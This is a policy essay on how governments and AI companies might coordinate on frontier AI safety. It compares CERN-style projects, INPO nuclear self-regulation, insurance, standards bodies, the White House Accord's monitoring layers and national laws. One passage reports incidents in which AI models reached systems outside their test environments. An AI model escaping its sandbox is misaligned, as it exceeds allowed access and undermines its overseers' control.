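In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan to build very large AI computing centres in Europe as a "CERN for AI". Others have used the phrase for quite different projects. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviewed CERN's history and sorted the proposals into five concepts, because scholars disagreed about both the form and the purpose of such a body.

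RAND proposed comparing the concepts using Michael Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool. Porter's model explains how much value an organisation can create and keep by examining existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. RAND wanted to find out which concepts might be most valuable and what coordination problems each would face.

The next table applies the method to two simple cases. The answers are illustrations, not RAND's ratings.

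| Force | Laboratory that builds frontier models | Laboratory for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | AI companies can pay more and decide faster | Companies do similar work but could use the results |
| Newcomers | A member could leave and start its own project | More laboratories would add to the common knowledge |
| Substitutes | Governments can buy access to commercial models | Few, where companies cannot profit from the research |
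| Suppliers | Needs huge numbers of advanced chips, mostly from Nvidia | Needs fewer chips but also access to companies' models |
| Buyers | Members may stop paying if the models fall behind | Members may stop paying because the results are public |

A middle power could gain a lot from the first laboratory, including computing power, trained staff and less dependence on foreign companies. The United States would gain little, because its companies already build such models and would face a subsidised competitor. It has more reason to support the second laboratory, which could solve problems its companies share, but it could also wait for others to pay. Members could discourage it from waiting by publishing the safety methods but reserving the computers and the choice of research projects for members.

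Porter devised his model for businesses, so it is better for judging whether an organisation could survive than whether it would make anyone safer. A safety laboratory that cannot keep the value it creates might still be worth funding.

### One project for the most powerful AI

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban competition by enforcing a moratorium on everyone else, and would share the benefits equitably among themselves. Companies could still make narrower AI systems. The three did not try to explain how governments could be persuaded to accept the moratorium.

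A leading state might join if it thought a race was likely to end in disaster, or if it expected to lose. Its rivals would restrain themselves, which it could not secure through its own spending. But it would have to give up its lead and its final say. If it cared about relative gains, it would have another reason to decline, since the countries furthest behind would gain the most technology.

A leading company that joined a joint development project would lose its main business. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI did promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But the promise applied only if another project was ahead, so it gave OpenAI no reason to join one while OpenAI was leading.

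A middle power would gain a vote over a technology it could not build and that might endanger it. The value of that vote would depend on the rules, and the largest contributors would probably ask for more votes or a veto. Some middle powers could bargain hard because they control something the project needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

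All members would also have to trust the country that hosted the computers. Spreading the sites among several countries, as the Baruch Plan proposed for nuclear plants, would help less with AI, because a government that seized one copy of a finished model would have all of it. Members could encrypt the model with a key divided among them, but they would have to decrypt it to run it, and the host would control the building where that happened.

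The leader could also build alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project under the direct control of the US government and recommends a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. The project would also develop ways to verify international limits and keep the option of abandoning the race. The US government might prefer this to MAGIC because American officials would appoint the board. Other countries would get no share and would have to trust the winner.

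Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan how it would use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away its adversaries' sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible. A promise of restraint after victory has much the same defect as Reagan's promise, because the rival must accept the danger first and rely on the winner's goodwill later.

### Access in return for limits

A leading country could also keep development at home and offer other countries access to the results. Cullen O'Keefe proposed this in 2024 under the name "Chips for Peace". Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undercutting them. Amodei suggested the same year that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful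 AI with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. He did not make limits on AI a condition.

The leader would give up less than under MAGIC. It would keep its models, win customers and reduce the number of places where someone could build a dangerous system. But it would have to regulate its own companies, which the Trump administration has been reluctant to do. An AI company might welcome the new customers but resist having to serve some of them at low prices. A middle power would gain computing power and models, plus rules on the foreign companies whose mistakes could harm it.

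AI makes this bargain easier to enforce than the nuclear one. A country keeps its reactor even if it breaks its promises, but a supplier can cut off access to a model within minutes. That power also makes the offer less attractive, because the supplier could use it in a trade dispute. Putting chips and a copy of the model in the recipient's country would better protect the recipient from being cut off, but it would also make it harder for the supplier to respond if the recipient broke the rules. The two sides could divide the risk. For example, the recipient could hold enough computing power for hospitals and public services, while the supplier kept control of its newest models.

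Open-weight models make access to a supplier's models less valuable. Suppose the newest American model is worth 10 to a country and a free Chinese one is worth 8. Access to the American model then adds only 2, which would not make up for a limit that reduces the country's benefits by 3. Members would have to offer something scarcer, such as chips or expert help. China may also make competing offers. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with a stated aim of helping developing countries benefit from AI. If Washington and Beijing compete for partners, middle powers may get access without accepting any limits.

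In February 2026 Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. He and two colleagues had proposed such a body in 2023, with powers to inspect and audit the most capable projects. OpenAI could gain if its competitors were inspected too and if customers trusted its products more. Middle powers would get findings about models they could not examine themselves, and perhaps a seat on the governing board, as some have at the IAEA. But the US government, not OpenAI, would have to sign the treaty, and at the same summit Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

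The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology, which makes inspections easier to accept. An AI agency modeled on it that only carried out inspections would give a country with no frontier AI companies some protection but no computing power. The United States, where most of the inspections would take place, would bear much of the burden.

### The Kyoto Vision

If Washington objects only to being bound, it should be willing to join an international project that places no limits on it. On 4 October 2026, twelve days after Trump's speech to the UN, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, an effort led by Kratsios. The others included Britain, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or India, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

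The countries pledged to give researchers more access to "super intelligence" tools, scientific data, computing infrastructure and experimental facilities. They also backed new ways of funding science and more support for young researchers. The one-page text commits its signatories to nothing specific, as Curry (2026) points out in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*. The terms, as IANS reports them, include no limit on AI development and no common authority.

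This fits the prediction, but it was an easy test. The American government led the initiative, so its support could equally mean that it joins only projects it runs. The Vision also cost the government almost nothing. A project in which it paid a large share and had one vote in 17 would better test what it will accept.

The Vision does not reserve much for its members either. It pledges to expand researchers' access, but it does not promise, for example, that a German laboratory could use an American data centre. The White House told Norway, which has not signed, that it could join later, as Rønning (2026) reports in *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ*. Until members set aside money or equipment for one another, a country loses little by waiting to join.

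Signing can even provoke criticism at home. The Vision draws on a policy report that Kratsios had delivered in July, *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), which has a chapter on "Securing U.S. Dominance in Critical and Emerging Technologies". Curry calls the report avowedly nationalistic and notes that it leaves out what science gains from international collaboration. According to Rønning, Germany's main research funding body said it would watch whether Washington used the Vision to weaken universities' independence. The head of the Norwegian academy of science wanted her government to openly refuse to sign, because she thought signing would support Trump's research policy.

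The Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI, offers foreign partners joint research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and by the following summer it had more than $5 billion in commitments across some 20 agencies, according to Daily Maverick's *Burning down the ivory tower* (2026). Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Each government will contribute $500 million over five years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development* (2026). The money will pay for autonomous laboratories and joint work on quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, according to The Nation's *Japan joins US Genesis Mission with US$1bn AI science funding drive* (2026).

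Japan is paying to join a programme that the United States designed. Japanese researchers gain partners and equipment, while the United States gains money and expertise without giving up control. The arrangement grew out of the two countries' alliance and an earlier memorandum, published by Japan's Cabinet Office (2025), in which they stated only that they intended to collaborate on AI and other technologies.

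The United States is also organising its partners around the supply of materials and chips. In a joint text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan welcomed the American "Pax Silica" initiative, which promotes technological progress and economic security among partners. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, also from the ministry, calls for "trusted collaboration" on everything from minerals and energy to computing. These arrangements may disadvantage countries that stay outside, but their stated aims are prosperity and security of supply.

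Middle powers can also pool resources with one another. In a statement from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan and Britain promised to be "AI makers and not just AI takers", with joint research on AI for science and closer links between their chip industries. Together they still have far less computing power than the leading American companies, but cooperating could make them harder for those companies or the US government to ignore.

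Any of these projects could include a safety condition. Washington could require partners in the Genesis Mission to report serious AI incidents and to test powerful models before using them in autonomous laboratories. It could enforce these duties without a global regulator by withholding its share of the money. Japan could ask the United States to accept the same duties in return for its $500 million. The response would show whether the American government will accept a limit from a partner that is neither a rival nor an international authority.

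## Rules, insurers and industry bodies that bring every competitor in

A government that refuses limits on itself can still impose them on its companies, and some American AI companies have asked for this. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. A company can sensibly ask for a duty it would not take on alone, because a law imposes the same duty on its competitors.

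Suppose four companies could each adopt a safety measure that costs 10. Each adoption is worth 4 to every one of the four, because it makes a serious AI accident less likely, and an accident at one company would bring investigations and frightened customers to the others too. A company that acts alone pays 10 and gains 4, for a loss of 6. If all four act, each pays 10 and gains 16, for a net gain of 6. But a company that skips the measure while the other three adopt it gains 12 and pays nothing, which makes a voluntary agreement fragile. A law that binds all four removes the option to skip the measure.

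Companies may also prefer a written rule to sudden government intervention. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases of their models in 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that settling such questions case by case was not sustainable.

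### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

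The utilities had a financial reason to care about one another's mistakes. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's liability insurance covers, the owners of all reactors share the next part of the bill. Each owner can owe roughly $158 million per reactor, paid over several years. A company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at someone else's plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO far above the NRC, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made utilities realise they were insuring each other.

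INPO inspects each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, including engineers from other utilities, who examine maintenance, training and management and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment and unplanned events. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), a plant can use these data to compare its reactors with each other and with the whole industry.

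After an inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). It gives the rating privately to the utility's chief executive, a practice that grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives. Chief executives have also seen one another's ratings at closed annual meetings, where the head of a poorly rated utility faces the people who would share the cost of an accident at its plant. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage.

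If a utility does not fix a serious problem, INPO's head takes it up with the chief executive and then with the board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would make insurance harder to get. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL reads INPO's inspection reports, and the results affect what each member pays.

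GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. The NRC, which does, issues licences, inspects plants and fines companies that break its rules. INPO lets a utility report its own violations to the NRC, but has to make sure the NRC is told if the utility doesn't report them.

Management at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania changed only after pressure from both the industry body and the regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

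### How much safer INPO made the industry

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median reactor was producing more than 91 per cent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. In 2024 performance was still near record levels, but automatic shutdowns had recently increased, and the industry was struggling to meet its target of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures.

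These are INPO's own figures, and output is only an indirect measure of safety. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, some weak plants closed, and owners learned from experience. No similar utilities stayed out of INPO, so there is no group to compare its members with.

The main independent study, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the success of the industry's self-regulation surprising. It draws on well over 100 interviews, which are good evidence that INPO changed how managers behaved but can't show how many accidents it prevented or how managers would have behaved without the NRC.

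Two layers of inspection did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in a presentation that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

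### Why AI companies would find this harder

For most of INPO's history, a utility sold electricity in its own territory at prices set by a state regulator, so it could teach another utility how to run a reactor and not lose customers to it. Some utilities now compete and have kept sharing safety information, but safety and income usually go together for them because a reactor that runs safely also tends to run without interruption. An AI company that delays a model to test it, by contrast, loses sales, and its customers can switch to a competitor.

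Peer inspection would also reveal more at an AI company than at a utility. An engineer inspecting another utility might learn a better way to maintain pumps, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see how to build a competing product. This is one reason AI companies have turned to independent evaluators.

Nuclear technology was also more mature than AI is now. American utilities had been running commercial reactors for about twenty years when they founded INPO, and reactors of the same type had similar faults, so INPO could say what a well-run plant looked like. AI researchers do not agree on what makes a frontier model safe, and an inspector who came every two years would miss several generations of models.

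The reputational link between AI companies is weaker too, since an accident at one might send its customers to another. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the six companies that signed a White House agreement in September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. None of the three can easily present such accidents as a competitor's problem. AI companies also have no regulator like the NRC. No American company needs a federal licence to train a frontier model, so an AI version of INPO would not be backed by a regulator that could close a laboratory.

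### When insurers can demand safeguards

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by making the company pay part of each loss, charging more for risky conduct, inspecting the company, or refusing cover. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He works for a business that insures AI, though that business did not fund the research.

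Insurance is most useful when a company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. For example, a company worth $50 billion might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company wouldn't buy it. If the law required insurance for the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $5 billion a year without the safeguard and $2.5 billion with it. Buying the safeguard would then save the company about $1.5 billion a year.

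But no insurer could pay $500 billion. An insurer with $20 billion would treat a $500 billion disaster as a $20 billion loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. The American nuclear industry has the same problem. Its shared liability cover is roughly $16 billion, and if an accident cost more, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

Insurers are good at pricing car accidents because the accidents are common, mostly independent of one another, and similar from year to year. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, and past losses are a poor guide to the risks of models that developers replace every few months. Thousands of businesses may also rely on the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their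 policies. An insurer with few losses to study can base a price on safety tests and near misses, but that price depends heavily on judgment.

Competition between insurers can make matters worse. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. He wants the law to require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single mutual insurer. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to attract business, and the members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners do. The law would also stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

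Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments intervene. It would also have very few members to share a loss. If it had five, a $30 billion accident would cost each $6 billion, which would give them a strong reason to monitor one another but might bankrupt the weakest. Trout sees less need for insurers to police ordinary product failures, because a company whose product harms its customers already loses business.

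### The standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Independent technical experts would run it, and the leading AI companies would pay for it. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point.

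Demis Hassabis has proposed a testing scheme that AI companies would join voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Hassabis based the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers.

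OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, now planned to set up their own authority.

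That change matters because FINRA gets its power from federal law. A firm that sells shares to the American public generally must join, a government agency oversees FINRA's rules, and a broker whom FINRA expels loses the right to do business. An authority that AI companies created by themselves could test models and publish standards, but a member that failed a test could resign and release its model anyway. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He was still calling for international standards on 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

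### The White House Accord and other promises

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed for OpenAI). Each company promised four layers of control:

1. monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
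3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent directors to receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a sentence that says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models.

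In December the companies met officials and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January deadline. Deadlines make it easier to see who has fallen behind, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

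In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed another voluntary declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the promises. The voluntary principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December hold developers and users of AI jointly responsible for foreseeable harm, but their backers did not intend them to shape future regulation.

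### Duties backed by law

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the law still applies to it.

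In the United States, state governments have acted first. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. California has also passed laws on AI auditors, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. An audit law covers companies that would never have invited an evaluator, but its effect depends on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

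At the federal level, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants agreed measurements, a way to report failed tests, and a duty to fix the faults.

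| Arrangement | Who must take part | Who checks | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposed body | Nobody at first; later, frontier developers selling in the US | Independent experts, with federal oversight | Eventually, the American market |
| The companies' planned authority | Nobody | A body the companies set up | Reputation |
| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies signed | An auditor each company hires | Reputation and perhaps official goodwill |
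| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, if it passes | Embedded evaluators | Depends on the final law |
| Illinois audit law | Frontier developers covered by the law | Auditors | Breaking state law |
| California safety law | Large frontier developers | State officials, using company reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | European Commission | Large fines or loss of the EU market |

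Only the laws address a company's fear of being the only one to hold back, because a company cannot escape them by declining to sign. The Accord may still make a law easier to pass, because if six companies are already paying auditors in 2027, they will have less reason to oppose a rule that makes their competitors do the same.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a rule required a testing programme that cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the programme, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

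Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities unless they built a frontier model. But exemptions do not help a challenger about to cross the threshold. The leading companies could also still write tests that suit their own methods. Independent experts on the standards body would reduce that danger, but the body would get its money from the companies it judged.

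OpenAI may have a second motive for wanting national rules, which is to avoid stricter state laws. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state regulation, and a weak federal law could replace stronger ones in California and Illinois. But the FRONTIER Act would require OpenAI to admit evaluators it can now turn away, so its support for that bill is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The terms of the final law, including whether it overrides state laws, will be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than its general call for regulation.

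### Foreign competitors

A national law can bind every company in a country and still leave them exposed to competitors abroad. According to ITPro, the only reason for a Chinese developer to accept tests by an American standards body would be access to American customers. If the tests cost 5, a foreign company for which the American market is worth 20 will comply, but a Chinese company that earns only 1 there will give up the market. Open-weight models are harder still to keep out, because people can download them even if the developer does no business in the country.

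Smaller countries have more influence if they act together. If complying costs a developer five times what each country's market is worth to it, no single country can persuade it, but six with the same rule can. The British government wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is to present his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December. A developer could respond by withholding its models, and governments whose businesses depend on those models might give way.

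Restricting chip sales could put pressure on a developer that doesn't need foreign customers. The United States and its allies could sell advanced processors only to data centres that accept safety tests. They would have to agree among themselves, and a new measure to restrict Chinese access to chips, which Amodei supports, is already meeting opposition in the Netherlands. The United States also withholds many of its best chips from China to protect its lead, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales. It could offer the chips to Chinese developers as a reward for safety, but it would then give up part of that lead. Beijing could still forbid the developers to accept. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Nvidia had designed for them.
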